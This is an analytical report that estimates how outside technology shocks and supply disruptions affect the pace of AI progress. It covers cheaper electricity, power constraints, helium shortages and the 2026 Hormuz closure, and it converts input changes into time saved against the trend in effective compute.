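# How technology shocks from outside AI, such as quantum computing, biotechnology and cheap energy, affect AI progress

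## What counts as an external shock, and which inputs to AI it can change

An external technology shock is an advance or setback in a technology outside AI research that changes the inputs, costs or direction of AI development. Advances would include cheap fusion power, a quantum computer that trained models faster than ordinary chips do, or a treatment that made scientists markedly better at science. The loss of a few key chip factories would be a setback.

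Forecasts of AI tend to leave out external shocks. Kokotajlo observed in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) that people by default picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arriving in a world much like the present one, though almost nobody expects the world to stay the same until then. How much a shock matters depends on which input to AI it changes and how far AI would have advanced without it. AI already advances so fast that even a large one-off gain brings later progress forward by less time than one might expect.

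### The inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model), algorithmic advances, and data. Compute requires chips, which take money to buy and electricity to run, and researchers have to find the algorithms and clean up the data. A usable list therefore has six inputs: money, chips, power, algorithms, data and researchers.

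How much does each one count? Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treated AI research as a process that combines computers and people, and used a standard production function from economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is research output (papers, patents or benchmark results), K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is everything else that makes them productive. The exponent α determines how much extra computing power raises output. Douglas and Verstyuk set it to about 0.20, the share of value added that American research organisations spend on things other than pay, instead of fitting it to AI data. At that value, doubling computing power with the same number of researchers raises output by about 15%, while doubling the number of researchers with the same computing power raises it by about 74%.

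*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) seems to find the opposite. The paper separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer on 809 language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Douglas and Verstyuk measure the output of a whole research field, whereas Mertens and colleagues measure the score of one trained model, which already benefits from years of researchers' work on algorithms that all developers share. Still, 0.20 is probably too low for a frontier laboratory today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest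 work*, a listing from the research organisation Epoch AI. There is no agreed way to convert an improvement in researchers into an equivalent increase in compute, so the effects of shocks to people are much harder to estimate than the effects of shocks to machines.

### Effective compute and how fast it grows

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one measure. It is the amount of computation available to AI, multiplied by how much more efficiently algorithms use it than in a base year. If a new training method reaches the same score with a third of the computation, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute.

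The growth of raw training compute is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x a year, which multiply to about 5.2x. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5x a year since 2024.

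Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval for the halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months. A 2025 follow-up by Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 6x a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold shared gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3x a year.

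At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates progress of 16x to 60x a year for models of 2023–2025. This is the yearly reduction in the compute a developer needs to reach a level that another model may have reached already, so it doesn't measure the pace of the frontier. One route is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, which reduces the compute needed for an old capability without extending the frontier.

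Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these estimates and settles on about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. It also suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than algorithms.

### Time saved at trend

A level shock is a one-off jump in an input or its efficiency, after which growth continues at the old rate. A simple calculation converts the jump into the time it saves.

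Write G for the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, so that after t years it stands at G^t times its starting value. Now let an outside technology multiply effective compute by m overnight. Ordinary growth would have taken some time τ to deliver the same gain, and τ solves G^τ = m. Taking logarithms:

time saved at trend = ln(m) / ln(G) years

On a logarithmic chart, the new path runs parallel to the old one, τ years to the left. With raw compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x, G is 15, and a doubling saves about three months. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply cheaper hardware (1.5x), more investment (2.5x) and better algorithms (3x) to get 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious.

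| Yearly growth of effective compute (G) | Where it comes from | 10% gain saves | Doubling saves | Tenfold gain saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | Genewein and colleagues | 15 days | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 15x | Compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 13 days | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 30x | Compute 5x, algorithms 6x | 10 days | 2.4 months | 8 months |
| 50x | Compute 5x, algorithms 10x | 9 days | 2.1 months | 7 months |

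The yardstick varies much less than its inputs because it depends only on the logarithm of G. Across the full 80% interval for algorithms, 2x to 50x, G ranges from 10 to 250, but the value of a doubling falls only from 3.6 months to 1.5. For harmful shocks, m is below 1 and the result is negative. With G at 15, losing half of all effective compute sets progress back by about three months.

For a shock to the whole stock of AI chips rather than the largest training runs, growth in chip sales is probably the better baseline. That gives G = 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, so a doubling saves about four months.

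A growth shock, meaning a lasting change in the rate at which an input or its efficiency improves, doesn't fit the formula because its effect in months depends on when it is measured. If a new way of making chips raised the yearly gain in performance per dollar from 1.49x to 2x, and nothing else changed, G would rise from 15 to about 20. AI would be 1.3 months ahead of the old trend after one year and 6.5 months ahead after five, and the lead would keep widening.

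Growth shocks can be harmful too. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) shows that if the physical resources going into AI each year stay constant and efficiency stops doubling, accumulated compute grows linearly instead of exponentially. An external shock that ended efficiency gains would do far more damage than one that destroyed a few months' worth of chips.

Even for level shocks, using the yardstick requires already knowing m, the change in effective compute, which is not the same as the change in whatever the new technology makes cheaper. For example, halving the price of electricity doesn't double the amount of compute anyone can buy. The yardstick also depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued without the shock. If raw compute stopped growing and only algorithms improved, at 3x a year, a doubling of effective compute would be worth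 more than seven months of progress.

It also treats raw compute and algorithmic efficiency as interchangeable, which they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012–2023. They ran small models with and without key innovations, added other researchers' measurements, and could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Much of the rest seems to appear only as models grow. In their experiments, the transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design when training used 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

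*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that multiplying efficiency by compute misdescribes progress, since better algorithms may stop helping if compute stops growing. In the extreme case, where all algorithmic progress was a by-product of scaling up, the trend in capability is a trend in raw compute, which grows 5x a year. Doubling raw compute then saves ln(2)/ln(5) years, or about 5.2 months. Three to five months is therefore a reasonable bracket for the time saved by doubling hardware. However, the evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale is thin, because the experiments stop at 10^18 calculations and the conclusions reach up to 10^23.

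### Graphics chips and the text of the web

Outside technology has changed the course of AI before. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) asks why deep neural networks took so long to succeed when most of the ideas behind them were old. Backpropagation, which adjusts a network by working backwards from its errors, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it twice. Deep convolutional networks, which later outperformed other methods at image recognition, date from 1982.

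Hardware held neural networks back. An ordinary processor (CPU) is good at complicated sequences of instructions, but data has to travel between it and memory along a single channel. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which overloaded that channel, though a different chip could do many of them in parallel. Engineers built special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but it died out because it had too few customers. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and a small research community could not pay for that.

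Graphics processing units (GPUs) were developed for video games. They do many simple calculations at once, as drawing moving pictures requires, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for their own work. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to classify pictures of cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on GPUs, the tipping point.

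Nobody has a clean value of m for GPUs, but the surrounding trend explains part of their impact. Douglas and Verstyuk cite a count in which the compute used to train milestone models doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010, and every six months from 2010 to 2022. When compute doubles every 18 months, a tenfold gain in raw compute saves five years. At today's growth of 5x a year it saves about 17 months, or about ten if algorithms also improve 3x a year. GPUs arrived when other inputs were growing slowly, so the gain they brought saved more time. The break around 2010 also makes them look like a growth shock, but investment in AI rose sharply over the same years, and the count can't separate the two causes.

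GPUs also show how a shock can change its character. Economists call something exogenous if it comes from outside a model, so that nothing in the model can change it, and endogenous if the model determines it. Douglas and Verstyuk note that their colleagues handle technical change both ways: some write productivity as a trend plus an added shock, others make it depend on researchers and equipment. In 2001, the demand for GPUs had next to nothing to do with AI. The revenue of Nvidia, their leading maker, then equalled about 1% of American investment in computer equipment. By 2022 it was 18%, and Douglas and Verstyuk read the rise as a sign that AI was taking a growing share of all computing. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes the general point that researchers shape hardware as well as adapting to it, partly by creating a market for it. (How hardware and software improve in response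 to spending takes equations of its own, which belong with the models of investment.)

Web text has a similar history. People wrote it for one another, and it later became training data for language models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030. That is roughly 7% a year, while training compute grows 5x a year, so the web looks like a large stock of data that AI received once. No sensible m exists for web text, because nobody knows what language models would look like without it. Developers now pay for much of their data, so data too has moved from outside AI development to inside it. The survey of algorithmic progress puts the revenue of one supplier, Surge AI, above $1 billion.

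### Shocks that redirect research

Hooker's main claim is about the direction of AI research more than its speed. An idea wins what she calls the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her modern example is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance collapses on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are tuned for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* raises the same worry that hardware favouring transformers may be holding back alternatives such as text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run.

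It is hard to know how often good ideas are neglected because they don't suit the available hardware. Hooker concedes that it is difficult to model whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and capsule networks may simply not be very good. But the mechanism seems right, and it affects how to read Gundlach and colleagues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing. If compute had been scarce and some other input abundant, they might have looked for and found different algorithms.

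So a new kind of hardware could matter even if it ran today's models no faster. The time-saved formula would not capture this, because m would be 1 and the result would be zero.

### Which candidates deserve attention

Kokotajlo wrote his list of possibilities for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He included whatever seemed both plausible before AGI and relevant to AI safety or policy, and he calls the list a brainstorm. The helpful possibilities include optical, neuromorphic (brain-inspired) and quantum computers, cheap energy from fusion or solar power, molecular manufacturing, better "study drugs" and genetic enhancement. The harmful ones include stagnation in chip-making, a nuclear exchange, a pandemic, and a solar storm that knocks out the electrical grid. An accompanying web page generates random futures using probabilities that the reader chooses. This is a very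 simple model of exogenous shocks, and Kokotajlo warns that it ignores correlations between the events.

This report excludes much of the list. Wars and pandemics aren't technologies, and software tools that speed up research are mostly AI already. Better conventional chips from the usual manufacturers are part of the 1.49x trend, so including them as shocks would count them twice.

Energy, quantum computing and biotechnology could change different inputs to AI. Energy affects the power supply, which Epoch AI judged in a 2024 study to be the constraint likely to limit AI first before 2030, ahead of chip manufacturing. Quantum computing could change the algorithms and, by simulating materials, the chips. Biotechnology could change researchers' abilities, which cheaper machines don't improve. The three also differ in how soon they could act. Hooker cites lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware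 made from new materials, and children with enhanced abilities would take about as long to grow up. Data centres already buy electricity, so a lower price would reduce their costs by the next bill.

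## What a change in the price of electricity does to AI

A lower electricity price cuts the electricity bills of the data centres where developers train and run their AI models. This helps only a little, because electricity is a small share of developers' spending. If electricity became free, the savings would bring AI progress forward by a week or two.

### Why the first effect is about equal to the cost share

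In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when one industry becomes slightly more productive, an economy's total output rises by the size of the improvement multiplied by that industry's sales as a share of total output. A large improvement in a tiny industry therefore does little for the economy. This result, now known as Hulten's theorem, holds for small changes and assumes that firms were already buying a sensible mix of inputs at market prices.

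The same reasoning applies to a single buyer. Suppose a developer spends $100 on computing, with $6 going to electricity and $94 to chips, buildings and everything else. If electricity becomes 10% cheaper, the same computing costs $99.40. The developer could also change what it buys, for instance by choosing cheaper chips that use more power, but for a small price change this would save almost nothing more. Before the price fell, the last dollar spent on electricity and the last dollar spent on chips must have bought about the same amount of computing, or the developer would already have moved money from one to the other.

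So the cost of computing falls by roughly electricity's cost share (the fraction of the total cost that goes to electricity) times the fall in its price. If the developer keeps its budget and its mix of inputs, the amount of computing it can buy grows by the factor

m = 1 / (1 − s × d)

where s is the cost share and d is the fraction by which the price falls. This m goes into the formula for time saved at trend. After a large fall in price, a developer that changed its mix would do somewhat better than the formula implies. Cost shares can also mislead badly about large shocks, mainly when one input can't replace another.

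### How large the share is

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful breakdown of development costs, though it is a few years old. It estimates the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's replication of GPT-3), counting experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. Energy made up 2–6% of the total, compared with 47–64% for hardware and 29–49% for research staff, including their shares in the company.

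The energy cost is the price of electricity multiplied by the chips' rated power, the fraction of that power they draw, the data centre's overhead for cooling and distribution, and the hours of chip time. Some of these numbers came from manufacturers, and others had to be guessed.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy made up 9% of the cost of the final training run on average, excluding staff. Chips made up 44%, the rest of the servers 29%, and the network connecting the servers 17%. Which share to use depends on what a developer would do with the savings from cheaper electricity. If it kept the same staff and spent all the savings on more computing, the relevant figure would be energy's share of computing costs, which is closer to 9% than 6%.

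Newer figures lead to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that running 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses $20.7 million of electricity a year at American prices, or about $1,000 per chip. Each chip can be rented out for about $2 an hour, or over $15,000 a year, so electricity is about 7% of the rental value. Its share of the owner's costs must be somewhat higher, since the rent includes any profit.

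The $1,000 looks plausible. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it pays for about 1.4 kilowatts continuously for a year, twice the H100's rated 700 watts. This fits with other evidence, as *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips.

Electricity makes up roughly 7–10% of the annual cost of an AI data centre, counting only construction and power. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the cost of building a gigawatt of AI computing at $30–50 billion, which is $6–10 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. That lifetime is an assumption, and the buildings will outlast the chips. A gigawatt running without a break uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $700 million at 8 cents each. Including interest, staff and repairs would lower electricity's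 share.

| Measure of cost | Electricity's share | Computing bought if electricity were free | Time saved at G = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a frontier model, low estimate | 2% | 1.02x | 3 days |
| Developing a frontier model, high estimate | 6% | 1.06x | 8 days |
| Rental value of an H100 | 7% | 1.07x | 9 days |
| Hardware and energy for a final training run | 9% | 1.10x | 13 days |
| A gigawatt data centre over five years | 7–10% | 1.07–1.12x | 9–15 days |

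### What free electricity would buy

At the 6% share, free electricity (d = 1) would let the same budget buy 1/(1 − 0.06) = 1.064 times as much computing. With effective compute growing 15x a year, ordinary progress produces the same gain in ln(1.064)/ln(15) = 0.023 years, or about 8 days. Halving the price, which would be an extraordinary achievement for any energy technology, would save about 4 days.

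These gains are also close to the most that cheaper electricity can deliver through the bill alone. While a technology that keeps improving chips can double their performance repeatedly, even free electricity would save only electricity's small share of the total cost.

The gain would probably be even smaller in the first year or two, because developers pay for electricity as they use it but buy hardware up front. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the training run used up $40 million in hardware value and energy combined. A fast-growing industry spends far more on new equipment than it writes off on the old, so electricity is an even smaller share of its spending.

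Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts of power worldwide. At 30 gigawatts and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is about $21 billion. The largest cloud companies had committed roughly $650 billion to American AI infrastructure for 2026, according to a Moody's analyst in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*. Free electricity for every AI data centre in the world would therefore have saved enough money to increase that spending by about 3%.

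Even that is possible only if someone has spare chips to sell. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the management of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, said demand was still far above what it could supply. If the number of chips is fixed for the next year, developers who save on electricity will mostly bid up the price of the same chips, and the saving will go to Nvidia and TSMC.

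By contrast, the calculation's largest omission could make its estimate too low. It assumes anyone can buy electricity at the going price, but in many places developers must wait years to get enough power at any price. Ostrovsky reports that getting connected to the grid has held AI companies back, and Cottier and colleagues warned that power can be hard to secure even when it is a small share of costs. A new energy source that relieved a shortage could be worth much more than 8 days, because it would let developers run chips that would otherwise sit idle.

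### Old chips and inefficient chips

Cheap power also affects which chips people use. A chip's purchase price is spent whether or not the chip runs, so it makes sense for the owner to keep running it as long as its output sells for more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

The H100 from the earlier example earns $15,000 a year and uses $1,000 of electricity. Its earnings fall as newer chips lower the price of computing. If that price falls as fast as chips' performance per dollar improves, 1.49x a year, the H100's earnings will drop to the amount of its power bill after ln(15)/ln(1.49) years, or 6.8 years. That would take 8.5 years if electricity cost half as much, and about five if it cost twice as much. This calculation leaves out breakdowns and staff costs. Where power is scarce, an owner may also scrap a working chip early to free its power for a newer one.

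Keeping old chips running for another year or two would be good for their owners, but it would hardly matter for AI as a whole. If the computing power of the chips sold keeps growing at 2.5x a year, chips older than 6.8 years make up about 0.2% of all the computing power ever sold.

Cheap power should matter more where developers can't buy efficient chips. In China, American export controls and pressure from Beijing have kept many companies from buying Nvidia's better chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, while those with foreign chips didn't qualify. It also reported that Chinese chips used 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, to produce the same output. The newspaper relied on unnamed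 sources, so the size of the discount is uncertain, and it probably varies by site.

If the numbers are about right, the subsidy more than makes up for the inefficiency. If electricity is 10% of the cost of running an efficient chip, a chip that needs 40% more power adds 4% to the cost of the same output, and halving the tariff takes off 7%. But that saving can't make up for a chip that is much slower, or that a company can't get in sufficient numbers. The subsidy looks more like a way to steer companies towards Chinese chips than to get much more computing. It may still have lasting effects, since companies that rewrite their software for those chips have a reason to keep using them. Methods that run well on Huawei's designs would then have an advantage, an example of Hooker's hardware lottery.

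### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 a war raised energy prices in much of the world for reasons unrelated to AI. It wasn't a technology shock, but it tested the same reasoning for a rise in prices rather than a fall.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, most shipping stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas cooled until it can travel by ship). In March Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and knocked out 17% of the country's export capacity. According to Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026), the two sides agreed in June to stop fighting, but American strikes resumed on 8 July. Qatar exported 3.3 million tonnes of LNG in November, still only about half its prewar level of more than 6.5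 million, according to UA.News' *Qatar recorded 41 LNG shipments in November*.

In a forecast published on 10 April, Epoch AI expected the war to have little effect on AI overall, though it rated some parts of the supply chain as much more exposed than others. The forecast can fairly be scored because its assumption that the strait would stay closed for many more months roughly held. By 10 April, gas prices had risen about 70% in Europe and Asia but had hardly moved in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses and whose export terminals were already running at capacity.

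| Part of the supply chain | Risk of disruption, April forecast | Importance to AI, April forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Low | Critically high | No visible loss of output by October |
| Data centres in the United States | Low | High | No visible slowdown by October |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Medium | Strikes in March; some companies still waiting in May |
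| Investment from the Gulf | High | Medium to high | Under review in spring; no visible effect on demand for chips |

### Chip factories

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan generate 30–40% of their electricity from gas, and TSMC alone uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity. Epoch AI nevertheless thought higher prices would hardly matter. It estimated TSMC's power bill for 2024 at $3 billion, which it gave as under 3% of revenue. (TSMC's revenue that year was about $90 billion, so the share was slightly over 3%, but the argument survives.)

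Electricity makes up an even smaller share of the price of a finished chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a $40,000 graphics chip on which Nvidia pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000 and makes a gross profit of $30,000. If electricity is 3% of what TSMC charges, it accounts for $300 of the chip's price, or 0.75%. Doubling the price of power would add another $300, which either company could absorb. TSMC's operating margin was 58% in the first quarter of 2026, so electricity would have to cost nearly 20 times as much before the company made an operating loss. The more serious danger was that Taiwan might run out of gas and ration electricity, though Epoch AI suspected that other industries would lose power before the chip factories.

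In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May. He expected no near-term disruption but warned that certain gases and chemicals would probably become more expensive.

Six months later there was no sign of lost output. TSMC's revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $46.7 billion in the third, above the company's forecast. According to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, TSMC's third-quarter gross margin was 66.4%, slightly higher than in the first quarter but 1.3 percentage points lower than in the second. TSMC blamed the drop mainly on starting up its newest production process. In April the company had expected revenue to grow by more than 30% in 2026, and in October it expected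 about 44%.

Materials became more expensive, as Huang had predicted. *TSMC (Q3 Results)*, a note by the broker Hargreaves Lansdown, lists them among several rising costs. The broker expects that TSMC can offset much of the increase by raising its own prices.

Epoch AI was right about chip factories, then, since the episode rules out a large effect on chip production, but a small effect would be too hard to measure. If electricity makes up 6% of costs and every data centre in the world had paid 70% more for it, the setback would have been between five and six days. The real effect should have been smaller, since most AI data centres are in the United States. Nobody could find a delay that short in TSMC's accounts, especially in a year when revenue was growing by 44%.

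### Helium

Helium was a harder test, because there is no good substitute for it. Chip factories use it to cool wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, and to keep other gases away from them. The head of Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, told CBS News (*Helium is way more important than you might think*) that hundreds of manufacturing steps involve helium and that a factory without it would have to stop. For such an input, the share of costs is a poor guide to what happens when the supply runs out.

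The Gulf, chiefly Qatar, had supplied about a third of the world's helium. Taiwan was especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. In April, analysts at Moody's warned that stored helium, recycling and long-term contracts would only delay the effects of a shortage on chipmakers.

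Epoch AI expected AI chipmakers to get their helium despite the shortage by outbidding other buyers. The chip industry uses between a fifth and a quarter of the world's helium, so the two-thirds of supply still available was more than twice what the industry needed. It was less certain whether suppliers could get the helium to the right factories in time.

Chipmakers seem to have found enough helium to keep their plants running. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data reported in Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. CBS News found that American helium exports had risen 70% since the war began and that spot prices had tripled. In November a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company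 shutting down a plant.

Other users got less than they needed. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory that works on cancer and Alzheimer's drugs half of what it had used the year before, and the laboratory had to consider which of its machines to give up. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, which mostly doesn't make leading AI chips, also rationed its deliveries. Epoch AI had predicted roughly this pattern, in which the buyers with the most money get what they need.

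The shortage wasn't over, however. Helium consultant Phil Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that it would probably end as soon as the strait reopened, but he thought the strait was unlikely to reopen soon. Some suppliers were drawing on underground reserves, which can't last indefinitely, so the lack of a stoppage by November doesn't show that there was no danger.

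### Data centres

The forecast for American data centres seems to have held up. TSMC sends staff to check on data-centre construction and power projects in the United States, and by October they had found no reason for the company to slow its expansion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. Companies also kept building data centres despite a jump in electricity prices. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

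The effect in Europe and the rest of Asia is less clear. Epoch AI thought existing data centres would keep running, but that a 10–20% increase in total costs could stop some planned ones from being built. Electricity makes up 6–10% of costs, so power prices would have to at least double, and perhaps more than quadruple, to raise total costs that much. The 70% rise in gas prices by April would add only 4–7% to total costs, even if electricity prices rose as fast as gas. But Epoch AI also cited an Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimate that a year-long closure could push European gas to almost four times its pre-war price, which would be enough to stop some planned data centres.

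In September gas supplies were still short and prices were surging, according to gCaptain's *More LNG Getting Through Hormuz as Producers Push for Transits* (2026). But this part of the forecast can't really be scored, because a developer that drops a plan before breaking ground rarely announces it, and some of the lost projects may have moved to America.

In the Gulf, Iranian drones directly damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March, and Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI thought such attacks might disrupt or cancel projects. Soliman argued in May that they had not changed the Gulf states' plans, noting that Brookfield, a large investment company, was going ahead with a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. But his evidence is largely statements by Gulf officials,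 who had good reason to sound confident. He also reported that some American companies were waiting to see how the war went and could "quickly ramp back up" later, which suggests that they had slowed down.

Soliman and Epoch AI also disagree about whether the Gulf's energy is an advantage. Soliman calls it the cheapest and most abundant in the world, while Epoch AI cites a researcher who found that energy costs more in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. The disagreement may not matter much, because halving a data centre's power bill lowers its total cost by 3–5%, and a modest increase in insurance, air defence or borrowing costs could cancel that saving.

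### Gulf money and interest rates

Epoch AI rated the risk to investment from the Gulf highest. The sovereign wealth funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, and oil and gas exports pay for much of what they invest. The head of QatarEnergy, the state gas company, estimated that the damage would cost $20 billion a year in revenue and take three to five years to repair. That loss is comparable with the Gulf states' total annual investment in AI, which Epoch AI puts in the tens of billions of dollars. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* cites a Reuters report that, in the spring, three Gulf states were reviewing how they deployed their funds, though Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said their long-term plans hadn't changed.

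If Gulf investment did fall sharply, the effect was too small to show in chip orders. This fits Epoch AI's view that most of the money for AI comes from the profits of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon and from global bond markets. Chip orders don't establish whether the Gulf funds kept investing, though, and individual AI companies that had counted on them could have suffered while the industry as a whole carried on.

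Other analysts thought the main danger to AI came from the war's effects on the wider economy rather than on power, helium or the Gulf. In the second week of the war, The Information argued that fuel prices have little direct connection with AI construction. But expensive oil can raise inflation, which tends to raise interest rates, and AI companies were borrowing heavily. Transformer likewise argued that the wider economic fallout could affect AI more than any shortage. Epoch AI acknowledged such effects but didn't try to estimate them.

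The critics have a strong case about the relative size of the two channels. A data centre might cost $40 billion and use $700 million of electricity a year. If its owner borrows the full $40 billion, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate adds $400 million a year. Electricity would have to become 57% more expensive to add as much. A one-point rise, which is well within the range that central banks move rates in a year or two, therefore costs about as much as the jump in gas prices that followed the closure of the strait. The effect would be larger for smaller cloud companies that rely on debt than for the largest companies, which pay for much of their construction out of profits.

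But the squeeze hadn't stopped the spending by the autumn. Amazon sold roughly $50 billion of bonds during the second week of the war, and investors had placed orders for more. TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion in April to $60–64 billion by October. Changes in interest rates also take time to affect spending, because a company that borrowed before the war keeps its old rate until it has to borrow again. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong said the biggest buyers could still slow down because of funding costs or a decision by AI laboratories to develop new models more slowly.

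The critics' argument also applies when energy gets cheaper. An invention that made electricity very cheap would lower costs across the economy, and if inflation and interest rates fell as a result, AI companies would save on borrowing as well as on power. In the example above, free electricity saves $700 million a year, and a fall of one percentage point in interest rates saves another $400 million. Rates might not fall, though, because building the new power plants would also take a lot of borrowing.

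## How fast power can be supplied, and when it limits AI

Electricity can be a small part of AI's costs and still hold AI back, because chips do nothing without it. A company with 100,000 chips and power for 60,000 has 60,000 useful chips:

usable chips = min(N, P / p)

Here N is the number of chips installed, P is the power available, and p is the power each chip needs, including its share of the cooling. The smaller term is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output. The elasticity of substitution between chips and power (how easily one can replace the other) is near zero. When power is the constraint, more efficient chips help by reducing p, but buying more of the same chips does not increase output.

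The estimate that free electricity would bring AI progress forward by a week or two assumed that developers could buy as much power as they wanted. When power is the limiting input, progress depends heavily on how soon they can get more of it and hardly at all on its price.

### What a year's delay costs

A data centre that draws one gigawatt could be finished, with its chips installed, a year before its power arrives. At the prices in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the building would cost about $9 billion and the racks of Nvidia chips about $15 billion.

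One way to measure the loss is to add up what idle equipment costs its owner. If chips' performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, year-old racks are worth a third less than new ones, a loss of about $5 billion. Financing the whole $24 billion at an assumed 6% interest rate costs another $1.4 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion.

The other way to measure the loss is to count the lost rent. An H100 chip earns about $15,000 a year and draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its overheads, so a gigawatt could run 714,000 of them and earn $10.7 billion a year. Subtracting a $700 million electricity bill leaves $10 billion. Both methods measure the same loss, so their results shouldn't be added together. The rent has to cover the equipment's depreciation and financing, and the rest goes to staff, repairs and profit.

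An owner who knows about the delay in advance can wait to buy the chips. That avoids nearly $6 billion of lost value and interest, leaving a loss of about $4 billion. Getting power a year earlier is therefore worth roughly $4–10 billion to the owner of a one-gigawatt site.

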